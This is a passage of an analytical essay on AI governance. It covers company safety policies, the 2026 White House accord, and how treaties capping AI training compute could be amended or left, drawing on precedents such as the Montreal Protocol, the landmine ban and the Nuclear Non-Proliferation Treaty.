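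Such an override has some justification, because trustees can make mistakes too and nobody has much experience with a body like this. But founders and employees hold much of their wealth in the company, so the trust might need to restrain the same people who hold the override. The founders lose their special vote if fewer than three of them remain in their holding company for 90 days. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety.

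### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four layers of protection. Each company should monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee the rest. The accord created no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

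Connor Martin used to negotiate binding agreements with companies for the American committee that reviews foreign investment. The law requires those agreements to be effective, verifiable, and open to monitoring and enforcement. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, he applies the same test to the accord and finds that it compels nothing. The signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers. Martin thinks a government lawyer would strike out those words because nobody could show that a company had broken a commitment worded that way. He finds the word "will" only where the companies promise to meet regularly about standards.

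His criticism of the text is a little harsh. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes another sentence, in which the companies say they "are committed to doing this" whether or not the law requires it. Outsiders could also check whether each company had appointed an auditor and a board committee, even if they couldn't tell whether either was any good.

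Martin's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that a company will move money and computing power from capabilities to safety only if doing so is profitable, and the accord doesn't change whether it is. In terms of the compliance condition, the accord leaves the gain from racing unchanged and adds only some embarrassment to the exit cost.

Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). If Congress takes Sacks's view, the accord could delay the law that Amodei wants.

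### An understanding that nobody wrote down

The spoken understanding between Trump and Xi on military AI is weaker still. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed in November 2026 that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included that commitment.

In the 2026 understanding, "involved" could mean that an officer approves every strike, or that an officer switches on a system that then picks its own targets for a week. Because nobody wrote the understanding down, a later president could deny that it existed. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, the White House published a sentence that later officials could quote. The 2026 understanding covers much more, which may be why it has no text. It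 could still be useful if diplomats treat it as permission to negotiate one.

### What soft promises are good for

The main defence of promises that can be changed at will is that the alternative is often no promise. Anthropic published its first policy two years before California passed SB 53, and the White House accord came within weeks of the September calls for a slower pace. A treaty would have taken far longer, if the governments had agreed to one.

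Non-binding promises are also easy to correct. Anthropic's first policy required stronger safeguards for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help. By 2024 the company had decided that the abilities it first listed didn't justify those safeguards, so it made those abilities a trigger for more testing instead. If two rival states had written the original threshold into a treaty, either could have blocked that correction.

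Public goals can push a company to do difficult work even when they don't bind it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company built an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards and met the goal in October 2026, almost three months early. That is encouraging, though Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result itself.

Legislators can then turn a tested practice into law. GovAI credits company policies with providing a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Laws also shape company policies. OpenAI now has a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* for models that the AI Act covers, though it still revises its own policy as it sees fit. Amodei has proposed legislation that would include outside evaluators and speed limits on AI that improves itself. But if companies weaken their policies before legislators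 copy them, the law may be based on the weaker version.

California's SB 53 already gives these policies some legal force. A large developer that fails to follow its own published framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But a developer that would rather not keep a commitment can lawfully change the framework, as long as it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days.

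## Rules for amending treaties

A company can rewrite its safety policy alone, but a government that wants to change a treaty has to persuade other governments, many of which then need their legislatures' approval. *Treaty amendment procedures* (Bélanger and Morin, 2023) sets out the default rules for treaties that don't provide their own. All the parties must agree to an amendment, or two thirds of them if they vote at an international conference, and it binds only the states that accept it. Treaty drafters often replace these defaults to speed up changes or protect a veto.

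### From a proposal to a binding change

Suppose forty states have joined a treaty that caps training at 10²⁴ FLOP, and one of them wants to lower the cap to 10²³. It first sends its proposal to the treaty's secretariat, which passes it on to the other states. Some treaties restrict who can propose an amendment. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, only the council of the United States and China can formally do so, and it may ignore other parties' recommendations.

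Many treaties then require a minimum level of support before the parties have to discuss a proposed amendment. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires a third of the parties to back an amendment conference, which would be fourteen in a treaty with forty parties. The threshold saves time on hopeless proposals, but reaching it achieves little if a few states hold vetoes. In 1991, more than a third of the parties to the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which forbids nuclear tests everywhere except underground, forced a conference on banning underground tests too. The United States and Britain opposed the change, and either could veto it, so the conference ended without an amendment.

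If the parties adopt the lower cap, each government still has to *ratify* it, which means formally accepting it after getting any approval its own law requires. A government can vote for an amendment and then fail to get that approval at home. It can also vote for an amendment it never intends to ratify, which Bélanger and Morin call an "empty promise". The amended Energy Charter Treaty got stuck at the ratification step.

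The amendment *enters into force*, or takes legal effect, once enough states have ratified it. If the treaty requires all forty, one slow parliament can delay the amendment for the rest. If it requires two thirds, the new cap starts with the twenty-seventh ratification, but the treaty must also specify what happens to the other thirteen states. They might keep the old cap, have to leave the treaty, or have to obey the new cap anyway.

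Letting parties that don't accept an amendment keep the old rule gives different parties different obligations. The Stockholm Convention restricts toxic chemicals that persist in the environment, and its parties have added many substances to the original twelve. When Bélanger and Morin wrote, Australia had accepted none of twenty additions, India had accepted eight, and China eleven. That may be tolerable for pesticides, because a country that bans one gets much of the benefit even if others don't. But if China kept the cap of 10²⁴ while the United States moved to 10²³, the United States would give up training runs that its main rival could still carry out, so it would probably refuse to ratify on those terms.

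### Four types of procedure

Bélanger and Morin examined 691 environmental agreements signed between 1857 and 2015, each with at least three parties. Just under half (335) had amendment procedures. Some had separate procedures for different parts of the treaty, so there were 491 procedures in total. Each procedure combines rules on adoption, entry into force and whom the change binds. Bélanger and Morin counted 124 possible combinations and found 52 in use.

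To make sense of this variety, they compare procedures on three dimensions. *Control* is how much power a single state has over changes to the treaty. *Adaptability* is how easily states can get the changes they want. *Flexibility* is how easily a state can stay out of a change that others have made. They end up with four types:

| Type | How it works | Share of procedures | Average amendments per treaty | Median number of parties |
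|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Veto | Any party can block a change for everyone | 34% | 0.87 | 8 |
| Soft Veto | Any party can block adoption; later, a party can stay out by not ratifying | 20% | 0.62 | 13 |
| Soft Majority | A majority can make the change; others can stay out | 39% | 2.75 | 38 |
| Hard Majority | A majority can make the change; others must accept it or leave | 6% | 1.40 | 30 |

More than half of the procedures let any single state block an amendment. Newer treaties are more likely to have an amendment procedure, but Bélanger and Morin found no trend towards easier procedures.

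Treaties with an amendment procedure had 1.42 amendments on average, compared with 0.10 for treaties without one. The procedure may not be the cause of this difference, since states that expect to change a treaty are presumably more likely to include one. Soft Veto treaties should also be easier to change than Hard Veto treaties but have had fewer amendments, which doesn't fit a simple causal explanation. States often use Soft Majority procedures for technical annexes, which probably need more updating whatever the procedure.

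The distribution of power among the parties also seems to matter. The United States and Russia are more often in treaties with Hard Veto procedures, while China is more often in treaties with Soft Majority ones, partly because it mostly joins very large agreements. Bélanger and Morin infer that dominant states don't want others to be able to change a treaty without their consent. If they are right, an AI treaty led by the United States and China will probably include vetoes, even if vetoes make the treaty harder to update.

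### Faster ways to change the details

Treaties that need frequent updates often keep a demanding procedure for amending the main text and add a quicker one for the details. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals lets its parties make *adjustments* to the limits on chemicals it already covers. If they try and fail to reach consensus, two thirds of those voting can decide, as long as that includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. An adjustment binds every party without ratification, normally six months after formal notice.

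In September 2007 the parties used an adjustment to bring forward the phase-out of HCFCs, a family of refrigerants, by ten years. It took effect the following May. But an adjustment can't add a new chemical, so the parties needed a full amendment to limit HFCs, which had replaced many of the older refrigerants. They adopted the amendment in October 2016, and it entered into force in January 2019. It binds only the states that ratify it. The United States ratified it in 2022.

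Shipping treaties use *tacit acceptance*, in which a change binds every party that doesn't object by a deadline. Governments were so slow to ratify amendments to the 1960 version of the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea that they replaced the treaty in 1974. Under the new version, a technical amendment takes effect on a set date unless objections come from more than a third of the parties, or from parties that together have at least half of the world's merchant shipping by tonnage. If the amendment takes effect, it doesn't bind the states that objected in time.

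Bélanger and Morin report that governments have amended the 1974 convention 58 times. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments used tacit acceptance for a new security code for ships and ports. They adopted the code in December 2002, and it took effect in July 2004. Changes to the convention's articles or to the first chapter of its annex, which covers matters such as surveys and certificates, still need express acceptance by two thirds of the parties.

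The Chemical Weapons Convention lists chemicals in *schedules*, which determine what states must declare and what inspectors may check. In 2018 somebody used a Novichok nerve agent to try to kill a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England. Later that year the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding Novichok agents to the strictest schedule, and Russia made a proposal of its own. Under the convention's procedure for technical changes, if the executive council recommends a proposal, it is approved unless a party objects within 90 days. If a party objects, the conference of all the parties decides.

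The conference approved additions from both proposals by consensus in November 2019, and they took effect in June 2020, about twenty months after the first proposal. They were the first additions to the schedules since the convention began in 1997. This procedure can't change the ban on chemical weapons itself, which is in the main text, and any party can block an amendment to that text by voting against it. The ban didn't need to change because it covers any toxic chemical meant for use as a weapon, scheduled or not. The slow update therefore delayed declarations and inspections but didn't affect the prohibition.

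In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas define a *framework convention* as a treaty that begins with loose obligations and leaves the details to later agreements, called protocols. This postpones the details instead of making them easy to amend. For example, the Vienna Convention of 1985 required states to take "appropriate measures" to protect the ozone layer, and the Montreal Protocol added specific limits two years later.

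A protocol can't bind a state that hasn't joined it, so a government can sign a general convention and avoid the more demanding obligations in its protocols. A protocol may also never enter into force. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste set detailed rules for transporting waste but left liability for damage to a later protocol. States adopted that protocol in 1999, but it still hadn't entered into force 25 years later. Villalobos and Maas therefore favour a hybrid for AI, in which the convention sets specific obligations where states already agree and leaves the rest to protocols. They think a purely general convention could be ineffective, as many others have been.

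### Two versions of one draft AI treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has published two versions of its draft treaty on superintelligence, one in a paper by Scher and colleagues and the other on the website for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Both set a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP and let the head of a technical body change the cap for thirty days in an emergency, but they divide the power to change the treaty very differently.

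If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* leaves lasting changes to a council of fifteen states. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council always have seats, and the parties elect the other ten. If the council can't reach consensus within 24 hours, a majority of those present and voting decides. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough to raise the cap, even if the United States and China both vote no. Oddly, raising the cap for everybody would be easier than exempting a single project, such as a medical model, because the same version requires two thirds of the council to approve an exemption.

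The web version makes the main articles far harder to change. Under If Anyone Builds It's *Article XIV*, a third of the parties must support considering an amendment, and then every party must accept it. Under another paragraph, if the council recommends a proposal and no party rejects it within 90 days, it counts as approved. The wording resembles the Chemical Weapons Convention's procedure for technical changes, but the draft doesn't clearly limit the procedure to such changes. A state that failed to answer in time might therefore be treated as having agreed to a change in the treaty's basic purpose.

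In the paper, the United States and China control amendments through their council, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds that they may "perhaps ultimately" be the council's only members. Once they agree on an amendment, it takes effect for every party, and the draft doesn't require anyone to ratify it.

| | Web version | Paper by Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting change to the cap | Majority of a fifteen-member council | United States and China together |
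| Exemption for a particular use | Two thirds of the council | Technical body, unless either state vetoes it |
| Change to the main articles | Every party | United States and China together |
| What other parties can do | Propose amendments and block them | Recommend amendments |

Scher and colleagues argue that their agreement can resist short-term pressure to weaken it, because loosening it takes consensus on the council. That holds when only one of the two states wants to loosen it, but companies could press both governments at once, or both governments could fear the same third country. The ban on developing superintelligence would then be as easy to repeal as a technical definition. The web version protects the ban much better, but it lets a few other states rewrite the cap, which neither the United States nor China seems likely to accept.

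A combination of the two might work better. The United States and China could keep their vetoes over the cap, while a change to the basic prohibition would also need the support of, say, three quarters of the other parties. Scher and colleagues prefer to require approval from only a few states so that the agreement can respond quickly. That is a good reason to let a few states change the cap, but it is hard to think of an emergency that would require dropping the basic prohibition within days.

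### The Council of Europe's AI convention

Governments have already signed one treaty on AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the EU, opened the treaty for signature in September 2024. The treaty requires parties to keep their use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

The Council of Europe's AI convention gives every party a veto over amendments (Council of Europe, 2024). Amendments can be proposed by any party, the conference of the parties, or the Committee of Ministers, which represents the organisation's member governments. The committee must approve a proposed amendment, which then takes effect thirty days after every party has accepted it. Canada and Japan are not members of the Council of Europe, so they would have no vote in the committee if they joined the convention, but they could block an amendment by not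 accepting it.

The convention has no faster procedure for amending technical details, although it contains few. For example, it sets no computing threshold and doesn't list prohibited systems. The preamble describes it as a framework that further agreements may supplement. Villalobos and Maas think most of its obligations repeat existing international rules and suspect it will adapt less well over time.

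Leaving the convention is much easier than amending it. A party can *denounce* (legally withdraw from) the convention at any time without giving a reason. The denunciation takes effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed, so a state that gave notice on 10 January would leave on 1 May. The Energy Charter Treaty was also easier to leave than to amend.

Each party can also change one important choice without the others' consent. It must declare whether it will apply the convention's principles directly to private companies or address their risks through "other appropriate measures", and it may amend that declaration at any time. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Norway chose to apply the principles directly and Ukraine chose other measures. The EU declared that it would apply them to companies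 through its AI Act. So when EU legislators postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems in July 2026, they also changed how the EU would carry out the convention, without changing the convention's text.

The convention is not yet in force. The Council of Europe (2026) announced that the EU had ratified it on 15 May 2026. In October the Dutch Treaty Database listed twenty states and the EU as signatories, but only the EU had ratified. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe, which the EU is not. It takes effect at least three months after meeting that requirement, so even if four more signatories had ratified in October, it could not have taken effect before February 2027.

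### Who could change the compute cap, and how fast

The table below applies these procedures to a cap with many parties. The times run from the proposal to when the change takes effect, and assume no unusual delay.

| Procedure | Who can change the cap | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| Amendment that everyone must ratify | All parties | Years |
| Adjustment, as for ozone | Two thirds, including majorities of two groups of states | One year |
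| Tacit acceptance, as in shipping | Two thirds, unless more than a third then object | Two years |
| Technical change, as for chemical schedules | All parties, by not objecting; otherwise their conference | One year |
| MIRI's web version | Majority of the council | Days |
| MIRI's paper version | United States and China | As soon as both agree |
| Emergency change in either version | Head of the technical body | Immediate, for thirty days |

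Amendment procedures that count as fast in other fields look slow for AI. If training methods kept improving threefold a year, an estimate Scher and colleagues cite, the cap would in effect become about three times looser during a one-year procedure and nine times looser during a two-year one. Even if limits on research slowed the loosening, it would be a strong argument for giving somebody the power to act within weeks.

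Majority voting can't provide that speed if the United States and China are the only parties, because a two-thirds majority would require both. They could speed up amendments by giving a third party some power, as the thirty-day emergency rule does, or by treating a state's silence as consent. The paper is unclear about whether silence would count as consent. One article has the technical body propose changes and the council decide by consensus, so either state could stop a cut by doing nothing. Another lets the body change definitions "subject to the Executive Council's veto power", which suggests that a state would have to object to block a change.

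The second reading amounts to tacit acceptance between two states, and it seems better for the cap. A state that wanted to keep its options open could still block a cut, but it would have to object openly, and its rival could ask why. But silence could also let an increase through, unless the treaty made cuts easier than increases.

The paper also does not expressly prevent the head of the technical body from using the emergency power to make the same change again when the thirty days run out. Either state could probably veto a renewal, but if the power is meant to be temporary, the treaty should rule out renewals without the council's approval.

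### Does delegation weaken consent?

The usual objection to all these shortcuts is that treaties bind states because states have agreed to them. If a technical body can lower the cap, a country may acquire obligations that neither its government nor its parliament approved. Small states have particular reason to worry, because under tacit acceptance a foreign ministry with too few staff to read every proposal can agree to one by missing the deadline to object.

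In 2006 an American appeals court took a version of this objection seriously. It declined to treat a decision by the Montreal Protocol's parties about exemptions for methyl bromide, a pesticide, as law that American courts could enforce, partly because doing so could mean handing legislative power to an international body. Under an AI treaty, a lower cap might similarly bind the United States internationally while leaving its companies free to train at the old level until Congress or an agency acted.

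The standard reply is that states consent to the procedure when they join, knowing that others may use it. Bélanger and Morin distinguish between control and consent. Under a Soft Majority procedure, a state loses the power to stop others from changing the treaty but still decides whether to accept the change for itself. They found only sixteen procedures that could bind a state that had neither accepted an amendment nor left the treaty. Most covered minor matters or states with little at stake.

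That reply works well for the definition of an AI chip but less well for the cap. If states could opt out of a lower cap, it would no longer reassure their rivals. The cap is also important because a tenfold cut could end a company's main line of research. A veto solves the problem for the United States and China. Other parties to the paper version would have no vote and no right to opt out, and they would lose their large clusters of AI chips if they left.

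The Partial Test Ban Treaty is the closest precedent. Its original parties hold a veto, and an amendment can bind the others without their agreement. But Bélanger and Morin point out that the original parties were the only ones able to carry out the forbidden tests, so the others had little to lose. Many countries that might join an AI treaty already have data centres and AI companies, so they could have more to lose.

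A better answer is to limit what the technical body may do. The parties could let it move the cap anywhere between 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP, require it to publish the test results behind each change, and require a full amendment for anything outside that range. Each legislature could approve the range and write it into domestic law, so that changes within it would bind companies without another vote. But at the same threefold yearly improvement, the cap would have to fall below that range after a little over two years just to hold capability steady. The parties would need a much wider range to avoid returning to their legislatures, and the wider they made it, the less anyone could predict the eventual cap from their original consent.

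## Withdrawal clauses and what happens when states leave

Members of the Energy Charter Treaty spent years trying to amend it, and then many left on one year's notice. How easily a state can leave a treaty depends mostly on the withdrawal clause, if the treaty has one.

### Treaties without a withdrawal clause

Articles 54 and 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties set the default rules. Without a withdrawal clause or every other party's consent, a state can leave only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. Even then, the state must give twelve months' notice.

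The phrase "nature of the treaty" is vague because the convention's drafters couldn't agree. *Terminating Treaties* (Helfer, 2012) recounts that the British lawyer Humphrey Waldock proposed two lists, one of treaties that states could leave, such as those on trade, military alliances or technical cooperation, and one of treaties that would last indefinitely, such as those on borders, peace or disarmament. His colleagues were divided, and the final text has no lists. If two states signed a cap on AI training without a withdrawal clause, one could later defend leaving by calling the cap technical cooperation, and the other could object that it was disarmament.

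North Korea tested the default rules in 1997, when it tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no withdrawal clause. The UN Human Rights Committee concluded that states could not leave the covenant. The UN Secretary-General took the view that North Korea needed every other party's consent, and Denmark refused to give it. North Korea apparently gave in, and in 2000 it submitted an overdue report to the committee. But staying was little burden for North Korea because it could largely ignore the covenant, so the case is weak evidence that the default rules would keep a state in an AI agreement.

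A state can also argue under Article 62 that circumstances have changed fundamentally. In 1997 the International Court of Justice accepted that this article reflects a rule binding on all states, but rejected Hungary's attempt to use the rule to escape a treaty about dams on the Danube. Huysmans and Crombez (2016) note in *Exit Clauses* that legal scholars disagree about whether the rule has any practical use.

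Under the law of treaties, a state's obligations continue until its withdrawal takes effect, and it remains responsible for any violations it committed before then. For example, a government that exceeded a training cap in March and gave notice of withdrawal in April would still be responsible for exceeding the cap.

### What a withdrawal clause contains

Some treaties have a *waiting period*, the time after a treaty takes effect during which no party may give notice of withdrawal. Most withdrawal clauses also set a *notice period*, the time between giving notice and leaving the treaty. Helfer reports that six and twelve months are the most common lengths. A few treaties keep some obligations in force after the notice period ends, as the Energy Charter Treaty does through its survival clause.

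Most withdrawal clauses don't require a state to give reasons, and a typical notice is a letter of two or three paragraphs. Arms control treaties are the main exception. Many require the state to describe the "extraordinary events" that have endangered its supreme interests, but let the state decide whether such events have occurred.

A withdrawing state usually sends its notice to the *depositary*, the government or official who keeps the treaty's records. Some arms control treaties also require notice to the UN Security Council, which lets the Council discuss the withdrawal before it takes effect.

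Some treaties restrict withdrawal during war. Under the Geneva Conventions of 1949, which protect wounded soldiers, prisoners and civilians, a state that gives notice of withdrawal during a conflict remains bound until peace is concluded and the protected people have been released and sent home.

| Treaty | Waiting period | Notice period | Reasons required | Extra limit during war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
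| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | None | 6 months | Yes | No |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | None | 3 months | Yes | No |
| Landmine ban (1997) | None | 6 months | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear weapons ban (2017) | None | 12 months | Yes | Yes |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | 3 years | 1 year | No | No |

National law can also make it harder to leave a treaty. In 2016 South Africa's government gave notice that it was leaving the International Criminal Court. A national court ruled that the government needed parliament's approval first, and the government revoked the notice before it took effect. Helfer (2019), in *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit*, also cites Estonia's constitution, which requires parliament to approve withdrawal from several kinds of treaty. To judge how secure an AI agreement was, a state would have to read its rival's constitution as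 well as the withdrawal clause.

### Does a right to leave help states to join?

Helfer compares a withdrawal clause to an insurance policy. Governments negotiate without knowing how a treaty will work, what the other parties will do or what shocks might follow. If they can leave when the treaty turns out badly, more of them should be willing to join, and they should accept deeper obligations. A government that can no longer accept the treaty can also leave openly instead of cheating.

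Suppose a government thinks a training cap has an 80 percent chance of working well, which would be a gain of 30. It sees a 20 percent chance of disaster, such as a country outside the agreement overtaking it, which would be a loss of 200. If it can never leave, the expected value of signing is 24 − 40 = −16, so it refuses. If it can leave early enough to limit the loss to 50, the expected value is 24 − 10 = 14, so it signs.

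But its rival would have the same right. Suppose easy withdrawal adds a 30 percent chance that the rival leaves at a bad moment, which would leave the first government 60 worse off. The expected value falls by 18, to −4, and the government refuses after all. Helfer also warns that states may leave whenever compliance becomes inconvenient, and that partners who expect this will invest less in complying. If drafters make leaving too hard, however, states may refuse to join or may break the treaty when it becomes more burdensome.

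Drafters seem to adjust withdrawal clauses to the problem each agreement addresses. Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, examined a random sample of 142 agreements and found withdrawal clauses in 60 percent of them. Almost all the human rights agreements had one, but fewer than half of the security agreements did. In a 2016 book, Koremenos found longer notice periods in treaties with *enforcement problems*, where each state would gain by cheating while the others complied. She found longer waiting periods in treaties with *commitment problems*, where a government may later want to break its own promise.

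Notice gives the other parties time to react to a defection, while a waiting period can outlast the politicians who want to leave. A training cap would have both problems, so its drafters might want a long notice period and a waiting period. But Koremenos's findings are about what drafters choose and don't show that these choices work.

In *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*, Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger (2020) tested whether withdrawal terms affected participation in 619 environmental agreements, accounting for each agreement's subject, the strictness of its obligations and how many states had already signed. Between 2004 and 2014, agreements that set no notice period, some of which may not have allowed withdrawal at all, attracted fewer signatures than those with twelve months' notice. This fits the insurance argument, but agreements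 with less than twelve months' notice, which were the easiest to leave, attracted even fewer.

The same study found that notice of more than twelve months made a state's odds of signing over ten times higher than notice of exactly twelve. This result is fragile because only about 2 percent of the agreements, or roughly a dozen, had such long notice, and in data from 1994 to 2004 long notice was associated with fewer signatures. States were also more likely to sign agreements with notice periods like those they had accepted before, perhaps because their lawyers preferred familiar terms. The study gives some support for including a withdrawal clause in an AI treaty, but it doesn't establish how long the notice should be.

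### Five countries leave the landmine ban

The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans anti-personnel landmines. More than 165 states had joined by 2024, but Russia, China and the United States had not. Article 20 lets a party leave on six months' notice if it fully explains its reasons. But if that party is in an armed conflict when the six months run out, its withdrawal does not take effect until the conflict ends. This limit matters because a ban on a weapon would achieve little if states could leave as soon as they wanted to use the weapon.

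In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the convention. The three Baltic states gave notice on 27 June, Finland in July and Poland in August. All five countries border Russia and cited its invasion of Ukraine. None of them was at war, so their withdrawals took effect on schedule, in December 2025 for the Baltic states and January 2026 for Finland. Poland's followed on 20 February 2026, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026).

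Ukraine had ratified the convention in 2005, and by 2025 it was using anti-personnel mines against Russian forces. It could not lawfully leave until the war ended, so in July 2025 it told the UN that it was suspending the convention. The convention has no suspension clause. Ukraine argued that nobody could have foreseen its present circumstances when it joined, which is roughly the test in Article 62. In *Legality and Reality*, the Estonian defence research centre ICDS finds this argument hard to sustain because the convention exists to restrain the use of mines in armed conflict. Global Rift reports that Canada and the UN also reject the suspension.

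ICDS thinks Ukraine's predicament helps explain why the other five left when they did. A country that gave notice after it was invaded, or only three months before, could not leave until the war ended.

The limit on withdrawal in Article 20 is meant to keep states in the convention during a war, but it can give them a reason to leave before one starts. Suppose a government sees a 10 percent chance of invasion in the next year. It rates the harm of fighting without mines at 100 and the goodwill it would lose by leaving the convention at 5. If it could leave on the day of an invasion, it would stay for now, since it would probably never have to lose that goodwill. Under Article 20 it cannot, so staying has an expected harm of 10, and the government leaves while it is still at peace.

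The withdrawals are hard to classify as either correction or erosion. Mines are as dangerous to civilians as they were in 1997, and Russia was already outside the convention when its neighbours joined. But Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 gave those neighbours good reason to think they had misjudged the danger. Estonia told the UN that it had decided to leave under "exceptional circumstances". The Baltic states say they would lay anti-personnel mines only if fighting broke out, so their withdrawal may not have put any new mines in the ground.

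Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that at least 6,929 people were killed or injured in 2025, the highest annual total since 2020, and attributes this partly to new use and production. The five withdrawals can't explain much of that total, because none took effect before the last days of the year. It is too early to say whether other countries will follow. So far, only states bordering Russia have left, and about 160 states remain.

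The five countries left because of a state that had never joined, and a training cap could similarly lose members because of AI progress in a country outside the agreement. If the agreement also blocked withdrawal during a war or an international crisis, a government that feared one would have a reason to leave before it began.

### Three older withdrawals

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. Finke considers it similar to an AI cap because each side gave up a possible military advantage from future technology. The United States gave notice of withdrawal in December 2001, and the treaty ended six months later. President George W. Bush said that it hindered the development of defences against terrorists and "rogue-state missile attacks", and that the Soviet Union no longer existed. He did not accuse Russia of breaking the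 treaty.

Russia called the American decision to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty a mistake, but in May 2002, during the notice period, it signed a new treaty with the United States on offensive weapons. In June, the day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, an earlier agreement to cut nuclear weapons that had never taken effect. The withdrawal was orderly, but Russia had no way to contest the American view that extraordinary events had occurred. A similar withdrawal clause in an AI treaty would let a government cite almost any advance by a third country as an extraordinary event.

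North Korea's withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was much less orderly. Article X requires a state to give the other parties and the Security Council three months' notice (Finke says six months). North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended it in June, a day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it would leave the next day, arguing that it had already served the rest of its notice ten years earlier.

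The law of treaties lets a state revoke its notice of withdrawal before it takes effect, but doesn't provide for pausing the notice and resuming it a decade later, as North Korea tried to do with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Many states have never recognised North Korea's withdrawal, and the United States considers the country in violation of the treaty. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006 despite this dispute. No other party has left the treaty, although any of the roughly 190 could do so on three months' notice. Something other than the length of the notice period must be keeping them in.

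A waiting period delayed the first American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement on climate change, but it had expired before the second. President Trump announced the first withdrawal in June 2017, but no party could withdraw during the agreement's first three years (Huikuri 2023). The United States gave notice on the first possible day, 4 November 2019, and left a year later, the day after the presidential election that Trump lost. President Biden brought the country back in February 2021, after 107 days outside. Trump returned to office in January 2025 and gave notice that month, and the United States left again in January 2026.

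The waiting period kept the United States formally in the Paris Agreement for almost all of Trump's first term, but it did not keep American climate policy in place. In 2017 Trump said the country would immediately stop carrying out the agreement. He also had a faster way out, because leaving the 1992 UN climate convention takes one year and automatically ends membership of the Paris Agreement. If negotiators put AI limits in a protocol to a broader convention, they would need to make sure that states couldn't leave the protocol faster by leaving the convention.

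### What states lose by leaving

Schmidt (2023), in *Damaged Relations*, found that a state's treaty partners hold its withdrawal against it, even though a state that follows a withdrawal clause breaks no rule. He studied 222 cases between 1945 and 2010 in which one state was the first to leave a treaty while the others stayed. He counted how often other states ratified treaties that the departing state had already joined, and compared members of the abandoned treaty with similar states that had never belonged to it.

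The two groups followed similar trends before the withdrawals. In the seven years afterwards, the members ratified 7.9 percent fewer such treaties than the comparison group. For a typical treaty with 25 members, that means about 29 fewer ratifications out of an expected 368. The outsiders' behaviour didn't change, although they knew about the withdrawal too. Schmidt concludes that states react mainly to broken commitments they have experienced themselves, and much less to a country's general reputation.

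For the compliance condition, the study suggests that states face a real but modest penalty for withdrawing lawfully. It is uncertain whether this applies to a training cap, because only nine of the 222 withdrawals were from security treaties and the study excluded treaties between just two states, such as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. If the United States left a cap it shared only with China, only China would experience the withdrawal directly. A government that expected a decisive lead in AI would probably accept 8 percent fewer treaties in exchange.

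Withdrawal can also change the treaty. Schmidt (2024), in *Treaty withdrawal and the development of international law*, argues that withdrawal pushes the remaining members to adopt reforms but makes negotiations on other subjects harder. Powerful states sometimes use this pressure. In the mid-1990s the United States and the European Communities left the original General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade and joined its replacement, the World Trade Organization. This forced developing countries to accept obligations they might otherwise have refused. A right to leave an AI treaty would similarly give the United States or China more leverage than a country with few chips.

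Researchers disagree about whether one withdrawal makes others more likely. Schmidt cites earlier work showing that it does. Arias, in *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?*, considers cascades unlikely after American withdrawals, because public support for international cooperation mostly survives them. No other country has followed the United States out of the Paris Agreement. But several states left the Energy Charter Treaty and the landmine ban within months of one another, in each case because they shared a complaint or a threat. According to *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, many regional powers that leave an organisation later return to find it little changed. A state that left a training cap might return too, but by then it could have trained the model the cap was meant to prevent.

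### How much notice an AI agreement should require

Finke bases the four months' notice on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. This assumes that a country outside the agreement, previously well behind, acquires enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale centre would take twelve months. Four months would be fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau studied.

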